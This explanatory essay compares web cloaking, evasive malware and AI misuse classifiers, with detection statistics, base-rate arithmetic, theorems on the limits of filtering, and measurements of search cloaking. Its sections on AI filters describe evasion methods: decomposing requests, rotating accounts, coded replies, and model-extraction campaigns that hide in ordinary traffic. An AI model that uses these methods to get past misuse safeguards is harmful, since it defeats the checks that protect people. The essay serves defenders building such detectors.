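# How harmful intent hides behind harmless-looking inputs: evidence from web cloaking, evasive malware and AI misuse filters

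## What misuse classifiers see and what cloaking hides

Cloaking means showing an inspector harmless content while showing the intended victim something else. The term comes from web search, where site owners were using it on search engines by the late 1990s. Scam pages, malicious programs and people who misuse AI models all rely on some version of cloaking to hide a harmful purpose behind content that looks innocent when a filter examines it.

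*Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) gives an example of cloaking from 3 May 2011, when the researchers searched Google for the word "twitter" and the name of a celebrity who was in the news. The eighth result looked relevant because its text contained the search terms and Google's preview showed a page with words and pictures about the celebrity. Google's crawler, the program that fetches pages for the search index, had clearly received such a page. But when the researchers clicked the link on a Windows computer, the site sent them through a chain of redirects to a fraudulent antivirus page that had almost nothing to do with their search. When they followed the link again while posing as a search crawler, the site sent them to its ordinary home page. It was apparently checking network addresses to tell Google's real crawler from an impostor.

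One link had produced three different pages, and only the one shown to the ordinary visitor was harmful. A reviewer who had only Google's copy would have found nothing objectionable, however long they read it.

A second visit under another identity exposed the site. Wang and colleagues built a system that fetched each search result once as a user and once as a crawler, then measured how far the two pages differed. This method is called cross-view comparison, and it means fetching or running the same thing under several identities and comparing the results. It works even when the site recognises the false crawler, because every page the site could serve has a drawback. If it serves the scam, it exposes itself to security crawlers. If it serves the celebrity page, it gains nothing from having recognised the false crawler. If it serves some third, innocent page, that page still differs from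 what the user got. The researchers tested this on 20,000 cloaked links. More than half recognised Google by its network addresses, and the comparison detected all of those. Since the sample consisted of known cloakers, though, the test doesn't measure how many others the method missed.

### Where a classifier can look

A misuse classifier is an automated system that labels an input, an output or an account's activity as harmful or acceptable. Search engines run such classifiers on web pages, antivirus companies run them on programs, and AI companies run them on conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers that run at the same time on the company's Claude models. Each is a language model that Anthropic has prompted or trained to detect a particular kind of violation. Together they must process trillions of tokens (word fragments) while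 using little computing power and penalising few harmless users.

The input, meaning the page, file or request as it arrives, is the easiest part to inspect, but it is also the part the adversary controls most. A surface-benign input looks harmless to whoever inspects it but serves a harmful purpose. The celebrity page of 2011 is a clear example.

A classifier can also read the output, such as an AI model's answer. This catches some harmful answers to innocent-looking questions, but a harmful answer can look innocent too. In an example from Anthropic, a reply about how to use "food flavorings" looks harmless without the earlier message that made the phrase a code word for chemical reagents. An exchange classifier addresses this problem by reading the answer together with the request that led to it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built one that first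 assesses the request, then reassesses the exchange after each batch of tokens the model writes. It cost about 50% more to run than the separate input and output filters it replaced.

A detector can run a web page or program and watch what it does, as well as inspect what it contains. It can open the page in a real browser, or start the program in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no damage, and record what happens. Adversaries know this, and *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), a Google-led study, describes malicious pages that first profile the visiting browser and attack only if it seems to belong to a vulnerable machine with a person using it.

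Stateful monitoring takes the widest view, linking requests over time, sessions or accounts instead of judging each alone. Anthropic does a form of this by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for each account. This can reveal conduct that breaks the rules only in aggregate, such as an automated influence campaign. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but the total doesn't distinguish bans based on a pattern over time from those based on a single message.

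Stateful monitoring needs records, and customers don't always want a supplier to keep them. TechRadar reports that regulated industries objected when Anthropic began keeping data from some models for 30 days. Anthropic's reason was that detecting an attack can require correlating behaviour across sessions, users and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) offers a compromise in which the records are kept in cloud storage that the customer controls.

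AI models can be inspected at points that have no counterpart on the web. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, these include a model's written reasoning and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Both can show that a model is dealing with a dangerous subject even when the visible text disguises it. But they provide only indirect evidence about the person using the model.

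### Split view and hidden purpose

The 2011 site had its scam page ready the whole time. Invernizzi and colleagues use the term "split view" for cases where an inspector and a victim receive different things from the same source. The scam can earn money only if the harmful content reaches victims, so a second observer who looks enough like a victim can fetch it too. Detection then depends largely on how well the defender imitates a victim. Evasive malware fits the same pattern, because a single file behaves harmlessly in the sandbox and does its damage on the victim's computer.

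When the purpose is hidden, unlike in cloaking, everyone sees the same input and only the sender's aim is harmful. A security consultant and an attacker might type the same sentence asking an AI model to test a company's network for ways in, and changing the browser or network address won't reveal a different version. In a July 2026 account of the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic puts penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in a category of high-risk "dual use" requests, where the difference lies in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A request may include neither fact, and a false claim of authorisation reads just like a true one. Anthropic chose to block the whole category until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. The block protects against attackers by also turning away consultants, which amounts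 to conceding that the two can't be told apart from the text alone.

How well a purpose is hidden depends partly on how much the classifier reads. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an adversary can get past a language-model classifier by splitting a malicious request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it across accounts. The purpose is hidden when a classifier reads each step alone, but the full sequence may clearly show harmful intent if someone can reassemble it. When someone with a bad motive asks only a single ordinary question, there are no other steps to combine it with.

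Some cases fall between split views and hidden purposes. *Eyes of a Human, Eyes of a Program* (Corbetta, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2015) examines web pages that use scripts and images to present content that a person understands at once but a security program cannot directly analyse. Every visitor receives the same page, so strictly there is no split view, but the content is on the page and a more capable program would find it. The coded reply about food flavourings is similar. For a defender, these cases are more like split views than hidden purposes, because the evidence exists and the task is to extract it.

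### When a difference is innocent

Finding two versions of a page doesn't prove bad intent. News sites send a lighter page to phones and shops vary their pages by country, and Invernizzi and colleagues count both as benign. Search engines ran into this problem early. Wang and colleagues trace the word "cloaking" in search marketing back to at least 1999. Marketing firms served one page to crawlers and another to customers because the text that ranked best was often nothing like the page the client wanted people to read. The firms made little secret of this, and in September 2000 a columnist wrote that every major performance-based firm he knew of did it.

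*Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Wu and Davison, 2006) builds on a distinction the pair had introduced in a workshop paper the year before. Syntactic cloaking is any case where a crawler and a browser receive different content. Semantic cloaking is the subset where the difference in meaning is likely to deceive a search engine's ranking system. Wu and Davison had checked about 1,000 cloaked pages by hand and found many that did no harm. Some sites removed visitor-tracking codes from the links they gave to crawlers, so that the page wouldn't appear to have changed at every visit. Others left out advertising links, which helped search engines because their ranking systems would have counted those links as votes of confidence.

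Comparing one copy of a page sent to a browser with one sent to a crawler can mistake ordinary change for cloaking. A college home page that features a different professor at each visit, for example, will differ between the two. Wu and Davison therefore fetched suspicious pages four times, twice as a browser and twice as a crawler, so that their classifier could distinguish changes over time from consistent differences between what browsers and crawlers received. They applied it to about 4.4 million pages in a public web directory and checked 400 of the suspicious ones by hand. In that sample, 91.5% of the pages it flagged were cloaked, and it found 83% of the cloaked pages. With only one copy of each kind, it found 90% of the cloaked pages, but only 77% of the pages it flagged were cloaked. Wu and Davison preferred four copies because they thought it was better for a search engine to miss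 some cloaked pages than to penalize innocent ones.

From these figures they estimated that more than 1% of the directory cloaked in the semantic sense. This is a lower bound, because they fetched every page from university IP addresses and would have missed any site that recognised crawlers by address. Their test also did not establish harm, because a page could deceive the ranking system and still sell its visitors a good camera.

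### Error rates and rare harm

Choosing between four copies and two means trading one kind of error for another. A detector's true positive rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Most classifiers produce a score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones.

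Mathematics alone cannot determine the right threshold. Invernizzi and colleagues plotted the trade-off for their cloaking detector, found no clearly best point on the curve, and left operators to decide how many false alarms they could accept. Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which their classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection of chats. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls a safety margin, a band of mostly harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that it misses fewer dangerous ones.

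Whether a false positive rate below 1% is low enough depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. In the example below, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. These request numbers are invented, but the first row uses the rates Invernizzi and colleagues measured on web pages, an 82% true positive rate and a 0.9% false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Real cases among the alarms |
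|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 82 | about 90,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 82 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 120 |
| 0.001% | 82 | about 100 | nearly half |

The table is optimistic because it assumes the detector still catches 82 of the 100 harmful requests as false alarms fall. In practice, a stricter threshold would miss some of those 82. Catching more harmful requests matters far less than reducing false alarms. At a 0.9% false positive rate, even a detector that caught all 100 would raise roughly 900 false alarms for each harmful request.

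The same detector looked excellent on its test data, where about a fifth of the pages were cloaked and about 96 of every 100 alarms would have been correct. An operator therefore can't learn much from published error rates without the base rate, which for AI misuse is usually a guess.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through the problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The share of alarms that are real is

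harmful cases × true positive rate ÷ (harmful cases × true positive rate + harmless cases × false positive rate).

Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 was suspicious. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of the alarms would be real. Based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, Axelsson thought people would stop trusting the alarms well before the share of real ones fell that low, although nobody had yet tested this in computer security.

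The harm from false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. Cunningham and colleagues have a small classifier read everything and pass about a tenth of the traffic to a stronger one, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time and no user notices. The same error rate would do serious harm if each alarm closed an account. A second look also helps far more when a web page shows different content to different visitors than when a request hides its purpose. An analyst who doubts an alarm about a web page can fetch the page again from somewhere else. Rereading an ordinary question with a possible bad motive gives the analyst no new information, and only outside knowledge about the sender can settle the matter.

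The 82% also holds only if the people sending harmful material don't react to the detector. Adaptive evaders do change their behaviour in response, so a true positive rate measured on last year's cases may be a poor guide to this year's. They are limited by how much they must give up in victims, money, time or quality of result to stay undetected. Wu and Davison expected their method to keep working "as long as the spammers are ambitious", because a page could escape their filter only by feeding the crawler very few extra keywords, which would gain it little in the rankings. Invernizzi and colleagues expected cloakers to become more selective about whom they showed the real page, which would make detection take more resources but also lose the cloakers some paying visitors. People who evade AI misuse filters often get a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguising a request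 tends to make the model less capable, by an amount that varies a good deal from one disguise to another.

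## Theory: the limits of judging a single input

If a security consultant and an attacker type the same sentence, no classifier can tell them apart from that sentence alone. More generally, the more closely harmful inputs resemble harmless ones, the less accurately any classifier can separate them just by reading them. Much of the recent work on this limit concerns software that tries to tell AI-written essays from human ones, but the same mathematics applies to any two groups of inputs.

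### The total variation bound

Let P(x) be the share of harmful inputs that take the exact form x, where x might be a request, a page or a file. Let Q(x) be the share of harmless inputs that take the same form. Any fixed rule for judging x comes down to a list of the inputs it flags. Adding up P(x) over that list gives the true positive rate, and adding up Q(x) gives the false positive rate. Therefore

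true positive rate − false positive rate = the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over all flagged inputs.

The largest possible sum comes from flagging every input that is more common among harmful cases than among harmless ones. Each of these adds to the total, while every other input adds nothing or subtracts. Statisticians call this largest sum the total variation distance between the two groups. No rule can beat it, so

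true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

Rules that rely partly on chance do no better, since their rates are averages over fixed rules.

The distance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how little the groups overlap. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, calculates the overlap by adding up the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) over every possible text x. The distance is 1 minus that overlap. At a distance of 1, no text comes from both groups, so a perfect classifier is possible. At 0, both groups send the same texts equally often, so a classifier that flags 30% of the attackers also flags 30% of everyone else, and its operator learns nothing from an alarm about which group sent the text. Two groups can send exactly the same set of texts and still have a distance above 0 if one group sends certain texts more often.

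When the distance is small, a detector with a low false positive rate must also have a low true positive rate. In an example from *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026), the distance is 0.05 and the false positive rate is at most 1%, so the true positive rate can be at most 6%.

Garland's main concern is that harmless people differ from one another. Harmless inputs as a whole may be far from harmful ones while one harmless group's inputs are very close to them, and the bound applies to each group separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the distance between security consultants' requests and attackers' requests is 0.05. A classifier that catches 80% of attackers' requests must then flag at least 75% of the consultants' requests. Its overall false positive rate could still be low, because consultants are a tiny part of the traffic.

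A working classifier gives a minimum for the distance, which nobody can measure directly. Invernizzi and colleagues' system detected 82% of the cloaked pages in their test and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest ones, so the two groups were at least 0.81 apart as the system observed them. A classifier that fails proves much less, because the groups may overlap or someone may yet build a better classifier.

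The distance also depends on the evidence the classifier receives. Schnell contrasts a finished essay with an oral examination, in which the examiner chooses each question based on the previous answer. Cross-view comparison similarly changes the evidence by giving the classifier a pair of pages instead of one.

If an AI model's answer depends only on the request, an attacker and a consultant who send the same request will get the same range of answers, so reading the answer doesn't help tell them apart. An exchange classifier, which reads both the request and the answer, can still help with coded requests, but not with ordinary questions asked for a bad reason.

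### Adding up weak signs

Several observations of the same source can separate groups that a single observation can't. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) start from the same bound and consider many independent samples from one source, such as the posts of a single social media account. As the collection grows, its distance approaches 1, unless the distance for one sample, δ, is zero, in which case more samples don't help. They put the number of samples needed at roughly 1/δ².

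A deliberately simple classifier also distinguished human from machine-written passages better when given two passages from the same source instead of one. Its score rose from 73% to 97%. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so guessing would score 50%.

In this invented example, a sign appears in 10% of harmful accounts and 2% of harmless ones, so seeing it multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by 10 ÷ 2, or 5. With one harmful account for every 100,000 harmless ones, independent signs of this strength combine as follows.

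| Signs seen | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the account is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 125 | about 1 in 800 |
| 5 | 3,125 | about 3% |
| 7 | 78,125 | about 44% |
| 8 | 390,625 | about 80% |

Eight of these signs together make harm likely, although none alone would justify even a warning. Linking observations is therefore one way to overcome the base-rate problem, which appears here as low starting odds of harm.

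The table can mislead because a harmful account has only a 1 in 100 million chance (0.1⁸) of showing eight such signs out of eight. A monitor therefore needs many chances to see a sign. Suppose that 10% and 2% are daily rates. After 100 days, a typical harmful account has shown the sign on ten days and not on the other 90. Each day without the sign lowers the odds of harm slightly, multiplying them by 90/98. Together, the 100 days multiply the odds by about 4,600, which raises the probability of harm to only about 4%. After 200 days at the same rates, it is above 99%. This fits the rough rule of Chakraborty and colleagues, which gives about 156 days (1/0.08²) because one day's observation has a distance of 0.08.

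Multiplying by 5 for each sign is correct only if the signs are independent. If the eight signs came in four pairs that always appear together, they would count as only four pieces of evidence, and the probability would be 0.6% instead of 80%. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise find that a detector needs more samples when the samples are related.

Combining signs only works if they come from one person. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assume a stable account identifier for their defence and acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts. If eight signs are spread over eight accounts, the probability of harmful intent is only about 1 in 20,000 for each account. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a provider that can't link identities can't keep false refusals low and protect robustly unless it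 has some independent signal. Linking different people by mistake also causes errors. Fifty harmless colleagues behind one network address would together show about one sign a day, so a monitor that treated them as one person would count eight signs in little more than a week.

Behaviour also changes. If harmful accounts learn to show the sign 4% of the time instead of 10%, each sign only doubles the odds, and eight signs bring the probability to about 0.3%. Ordinary users' behaviour can change too. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied campaigns that use many accounts to collect an AI model's answers and train a copy on them. In the public chat logs Khilar used, the degree to which ordinary users' behaviour moved together doubled between two periods. The detection rate of every detector Khilar built fell sharply when a campaign grew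 slowly while the monitor was still learning what was normal.

Linking accounts into groups raises the overlap problem again, because there are also harmless groups, such as a class with a homework deadline that sends similar questions from hundreds of accounts. Khilar proves that if a harmless group behaving exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks, a monitor with a false alarm rate of α can detect the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if false alarms occur in 1% of weeks and such a group appears in half of all weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign in at most 2% of weeks. But if the campaign differs even slightly from ordinary users, the defender can detect it by watching for longer. Halving the statistical difference between them doubles the time needed.

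### Evasion cost

These calculations treat the adversary's behaviour as fixed, but an adversary can respond to a detector, usually at some loss. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) included that loss in a model of classification as a game between two players. The classifier labels each item by its features, such as the words in an email. The adversary can alter the features of malicious items, losing something with each change and gaining a fixed amount for every item that gets through.

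The adversary's best strategy is to find the changes that would let an item pass with the least loss to the adversary, and to make them only if the gain exceeds that loss. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't rewrite an email so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product.

Evasion cost is whatever an evader gives up to stay undetected. In the game, it is the least an evader can give up and still have a disguise that works. The defender wins if that is more than the evader stands to gain, even if some disguises would still go undetected.

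Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. Their baseline was naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, which adds up the evidence from each word as though the words were independent. It missed 94 spam messages. They then let the spammer add innocent words, losing 1 point for each word added and gaining 20 for each message delivered, and the filter missed all 481.

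A second filter took the spammer's best strategy into account. For each message, it estimated how much spam someone could have turned into that message with little effort, and counted this as evidence that the message was spam. It missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the second missed 164.

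The recovery is impressive, but the conditions favored the defender. Each side knew the other's costs and gains, and the spammer wrongly believed the filter was still the naive one. The spammer also had an advantage, because it knew exactly how the naive filter worked. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker might learn enough about a classifier to defeat it.

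Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, and in the word-adding version the game never settled. Words that the spammer added to look innocent became marks of spam in the next round, so the spammer dropped them, and they then looked innocent again. The filter's performance swung between two levels, so a good result in one round is little guide to the next.

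A filter can deter an adversary even if it misses most disguised attempts. In a made-up example, each attempt costs $10 and a success is worth $100. Without a disguise, 5% of attempts get past the filter, so the average return is $5 and the adversary loses money. With a disguise, 60% get through, but the disguise costs another $10 and reduces the value of a success to $25. The average return is then $15 on costs of $20, so the adversary still loses money.

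If success were worth 1,000 instead, the disguised attempt would return 150 for the same 20, and the adversary would go ahead. Deterrence therefore depends on how much the adversary wants the result, which matters a great deal when the result is a weapon rather than a spam sale. It also depends on whether each attempt needs a new disguise, because someone who can reuse one disguise for a thousand attempts spends very little on each one.

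Khilar gives one of the few measurements of how much attackers lose by evading detection when they target AI models. Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each type of campaign collected. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that a detectable campaign did. This figure comes from a single test on school mathematics with 3,000 queries per campaign, and 42% might still be enough for an attacker.

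Khilar's theory supports the same conclusion. The attacker who is hardest to detect sends the same questions as ordinary users, but sends the ones useful to the attack slightly more often. If the monitor knows which accounts to watch, the number of extra useful questions the attacker can hide grows only with the square root of the total number of questions. In Khilar's data, which cover 12 weeks and nearly 20,000 questions, ordinary users would have sent roughly 290 useful questions anyway, and an attacker could have hidden about 51 more. Sending four times as many questions would only double the 51.

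### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several theorems show that, for some broad tasks, nobody can build a perfect detector that would make these trade-offs unnecessary. These are worst-case results. They show that every detector of a given kind will fail on some input or system, but they don't estimate how often.

The oldest of these results concerns malicious programs. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a possibly modified copy of itself. Cohen proved that no procedure can correctly decide whether any given program is a virus, either by examining its code or by watching what it does. The theorem assumes a general-purpose computer and a procedure that always reaches an answer and is never wrong, so it does not rule out a detector that makes occasional mistakes.

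Viruses are hard to identify partly because they use the same functions as legitimate software. Cohen's example is a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets the definition of a virus, although programmers do this routinely and without harm.

No scheme can detect every virus, but Cohen still saw a use for detection because a scheme can be built to detect any particular virus. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses, and raising an alarm when events that are rare in normal use become too frequent. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but the virus would then spread more slowly. Seventeen years later, Dalvi and colleagues included what an attacker loses by evading detection in a game-theoretic model.

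Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, extended the argument to language models. They use "semantic censorship" to mean filtering by what a text means or what a program does, rather than by listed words. For programs, they rely on Rice's theorem, which says that for any non-trivial question about what programs compute, no algorithm can answer correctly for every program. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to models with limited inputs and outputs.

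Another result therefore covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that the filter doesn't know which one the user has in mind. It also assumes that a transformed text is forbidden whenever the original is forbidden and the recipient can recover it. Under these assumptions, a consistent filter must forbid every output or none.

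The last assumption is very strong. A weather report could stand for almost anything under some code, so a filter that must rule out every harmful meaning has to block weather reports. Deployed classifiers work with probabilities, and a code that nobody has mentioned is improbable. The theorem also covers only filters that judge the output alone, whereas an exchange classifier might see the user's instructions for the code. Glukhov and colleagues say the theorem doesn't extend to filtering inputs. They also note that the models of 2023 often couldn't carry out complicated transformations reliably, though they expected models that could run code to manage. They recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem and adding access controls and user monitoring.

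*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have limited computing power and need not be perfect. Its main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output, such that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computation, however many machines they use.

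The theorem describes a limit set by the filter's computing power, while the total variation bound describes one set by the information in the input. The harmful prompts in the theorem differ from the innocent ones, and a filter with as much computing time as the model could find the difference. These prompts are more like coded messages than like ordinary questions asked with a bad motive, which extra computing can't help a filter detect. Defenders can respond by giving the filter more computing time or by reading the model's activations, as some developers already do.

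Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check outputs, where even a filter slower than the model fails. But the result assumes a kind of harm that neither the filter nor the model can recognise in any reasonable time. That might include a business plan with damaging consequences years later, but it would not include plainly written instructions for a weapon.

The researchers designed the model in the main theorem for the proof, and in 2025 they acknowledged that its behaviour might be contrived. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they defend the choice by arguing that an outside body's filter should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a fair objection to a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that any particular commercial model has the same weakness.

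Quanta Magazine wrote in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that such systems "can never be completely safe". This is reasonable as a statement about guarantees, but it leaves open how hard the holes are to find and how much an attacker loses by using them, which matter more to someone running a service.

Measurements suggest that gaps in filtering also exist in practice. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, 2026) tested a range of current models behind filters with different computing budgets. More filtering reduced the rate of harmful output but never eliminated it. This doesn't confirm the theorems, since the remaining failures may reflect weaknesses in the filters Dutt chose, but operators should expect the same pattern.

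Virus detection has had its own impossibility theorem for decades. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends methods that work well in practice. Most spammers and malware authors don't construct the hardest possible case because they have easier ways to sell their products. The total variation bound, by contrast, limits detection of even the least sophisticated adversary. Someone who asks an ordinary question for a bad reason needs no cryptography or other effort to evade detection, because there is nothing to disguise.

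## Field measurements of search and ad cloaking

Unlike a bad motive, a cloaked page leaves evidence that outsiders can collect and count. Wang and colleagues measured cloaking on search engines in 2011, and Invernizzi and colleagues measured it in search results and advertisements in 2016. The rates they found are out of date because search ranking, ad review and the cloaking trade have all changed, but their methods and the errors in them are still relevant to anyone building a detector.

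### Five months of search results

From March to August 2011, Wang and colleagues ran a crawler called Dagger over the top 100 results for each search on Google, Yahoo and Bing, more than 47 million results in all. Some searches used trending terms, such as celebrity names, which Dagger took from public lists of popular searches and refreshed every four hours. The others used 230 drug terms typical of online pharmacies that advertise through spam, and Dagger repeated these searches daily.

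Dagger filtered the candidates in stages. It first discarded pages that gave a user and a crawler almost the same text, which removed nearly 90% of the candidates. It then compared the user's page with the snippet, the short excerpt shown under each link in search results. The snippet comes from the copy that the search engine's real crawler received, so it showed part of a page that Dagger could not fetch itself. Finally, Dagger compared the structure of the user's page and the crawler's page, because a blog may change its text every day but seldom changes its layout.

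| Search engine | Cloaked results, trending terms (March to early May) | Cloaked results, drug terms (whole period) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Yahoo | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Bing | 0.25% | 4.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the columns to time. Drug names stay the same for years, so a cloaker has time to raise a page's rank, whereas a celebrity scandal lasts a few days and everyone competes to rank for it. The cloaked pages' positions fit this explanation. They were spread evenly over the top 100 for drug terms, but for trending terms on Google they were 4.7 times as common in the last ten places as in the first ten.

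Bing's figures may be low because it was better at catching cloakers, but Wang and colleagues found signs that cloakers targeted it less. Large networks of pages built to push scams up the rankings kept appearing in Google's and Yahoo's results but not in Bing's.

Cloaking rates varied more by search term than by search engine. On Google, 61% of results for the worst drug term were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median term. The 9.4% average therefore depends heavily on which 230 terms were chosen and is not a reliable estimate for search as a whole.

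When the researchers checked samples of flagged results by hand, 29 of 317 from Google (9.1%) and 9 of 75 from Yahoo (12%) were benign. These percentages are shares of flagged results, not of all benign results, so they are not false positive rates. If the Google share held for drug terms, the rate of cloaking with bad intent for those terms would fall from 9.4% to about 8.5%.

To find out what the cloaked pages led to, Wang and colleagues grouped Google's cloaked results for trending terms by page structure and labelled the 62 largest groups. These groups held 61% of the cloaked results, and about four-fifths of those were used to sell traffic through advertising networks, typically to fake antivirus software, dubious surveys or pages full of paid links. So roughly half of all the cloaked results demonstrably led to abuse. The researchers suspected that the unlabelled results contained more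 harmless pages and more pages that existed only to link to others.

### Why a vanished result proves little

For trending terms, nearly 40% of cloaked results left Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of all results. Google catching cloakers probably explains some of the difference, but Wang and colleagues could observe only the rankings. A page can also drop out because the ranking formula changes or the tricks that lifted it stop working, and both are more likely to affect a hurriedly promoted scam page than an established news site. Removing a cloaked page also didn't necessarily make the results cleaner, because another could take its place.

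Google's warnings are somewhat better evidence of detection. Google labels results that lead to malware or phishing pages as harmful, and Wang and colleagues counted the labels each time they repeated a search. The count was nearly 2.5 times its initial level after one day and nearly five times after a week. Google was evidently discovering harmful pages over hours and days, although not every page it labelled was cloaked.

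The pages stayed cloaked much longer than they kept their search rankings, with more than 80% still cloaked after a week. Many were on hacked legitimate sites, whose owners had little chance of noticing because they saw the original page when they typed in the address. Only visitors who clicked through from a search result saw the scam.

Most cloaked results kept their high rankings for at least 12 hours, so Wang and colleagues concluded that cloaking would be profitable as long as 12 hours of traffic earned more than it cost to get a page ranked. A search engine could therefore make cloaking less profitable by removing results faster, even if nobody repaired the hacked sites.

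Cloakers could also lose income if the programs paying them were disrupted. Pages that redirected visitors made up about 41% of Google's cloaked results in the spring of 2011 and under 9% after early June, while the share showing errors tripled. The change roughly coincided with the disruption of programs that paid people to spread fake antivirus software. Wang and colleagues present the link only as anecdotal, but it is plausible.

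### How cross-view comparison works in detail

Dagger relied on fixed thresholds and didn't run a page's scripts, so it could miss content that appears only in a full browser. Invernizzi and colleagues wanted a more general detector, so they first obtained ten cloaking packages from underground sellers, priced from $167 to $13,188, and analyzed their code.

The packages sorted visitors by the network they came from, the browser they used, and their context, meaning how they had arrived and behaved. Expensive and cheap packages had largely converged on the same cues. The researchers saw no reason for sellers to develop subtler cues while the existing ones worked, so a detector built in 2016 faced cloakers who had been under little pressure to improve.

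The detector visits each address 33 times, three times under each of 11 profiles. Each profile combines a type of browser (desktop, phone, or a program that fetches pages without running scripts), a network (Google's own, a cloud data centre, a home connection or a mobile carrier) and a context.

The system picks the fetch that generated the most network activity from each profile's three, and compares that copy with the copies from the other profiles. It measures how much they differ in visible text, code, embedded images, on-screen appearance and the requests the browser made while loading. It also estimates the topics of the words and pictures, so that two differently worded pages about handbags count as similar.

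The repeat fetches serve the same purpose as Wu and Davison's extra copies, which separated ordinary change from cloaking. The system measures how much the page varies when the same profile fetches it again, then divides:

scaled difference = difference between two profiles ÷ average difference between repeat fetches by one profile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper's front page differs by 30% between a crawler and a user, and by 25% between repeat fetches. The scaled difference is 30/25, or 1.2, which is unremarkable. A shop's page that also differs by 30% between crawler and user, but by only 2% between repeat fetches, has a scaled difference of 15.

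The classifier receives these ratios, the page's normal variation and some facts about all 33 visits, such as how many different sites they ended on. It consists of many randomised decision trees, which learned from labelled examples which combinations of differences indicate cloaking. The examples were 75,079 uncloaked pages from a list of popular websites and 19,867 counterfeit luxury storefronts that other researchers had found hiding from Google's crawler. Invernizzi and colleagues trained the classifier on nine-tenths of the pages and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until every page had been tested.

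The detector classified 95.5% of pages correctly, wrongly flagged 0.9% of the uncloaked pages and missed 18% of the cloaked ones. The 95.5% is the least useful of these figures because 79% of the pages were uncloaked, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 79% accurate.

The researchers also tried a version that needed no labelled examples and sorted pages into clusters by their measurements. Its accuracy was 84.6%, which is much worse than it sounds given that baseline. It missed 38.9% of the cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the honest ones, more than ten times the original version's rate. On these figures, labelled examples were worth the effort, even though they go out of date as cloakers change their methods.

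### What the detector needed and where it failed

The most informative single sign was a script that redirected visitors to another site. It appeared on 41.8% of the cloaked pages and 0.62% of the uncloaked ones, so a detector that relied on it alone would have missed more than half of the cloaked pages.

Invernizzi and colleagues then trained the classifier on one kind of comparison at a time. It missed the fewest cloaked pages when using page structure, and screenshots were among the worst. When they instead removed one kind at a time from the full system, removing screenshots caused the most misses and removing page structure made the least difference. This is probably because several other comparisons also pick up changes in a page's structure, whereas some cloaking software swaps only a single picture, which a comparison of text or code can easily miss.

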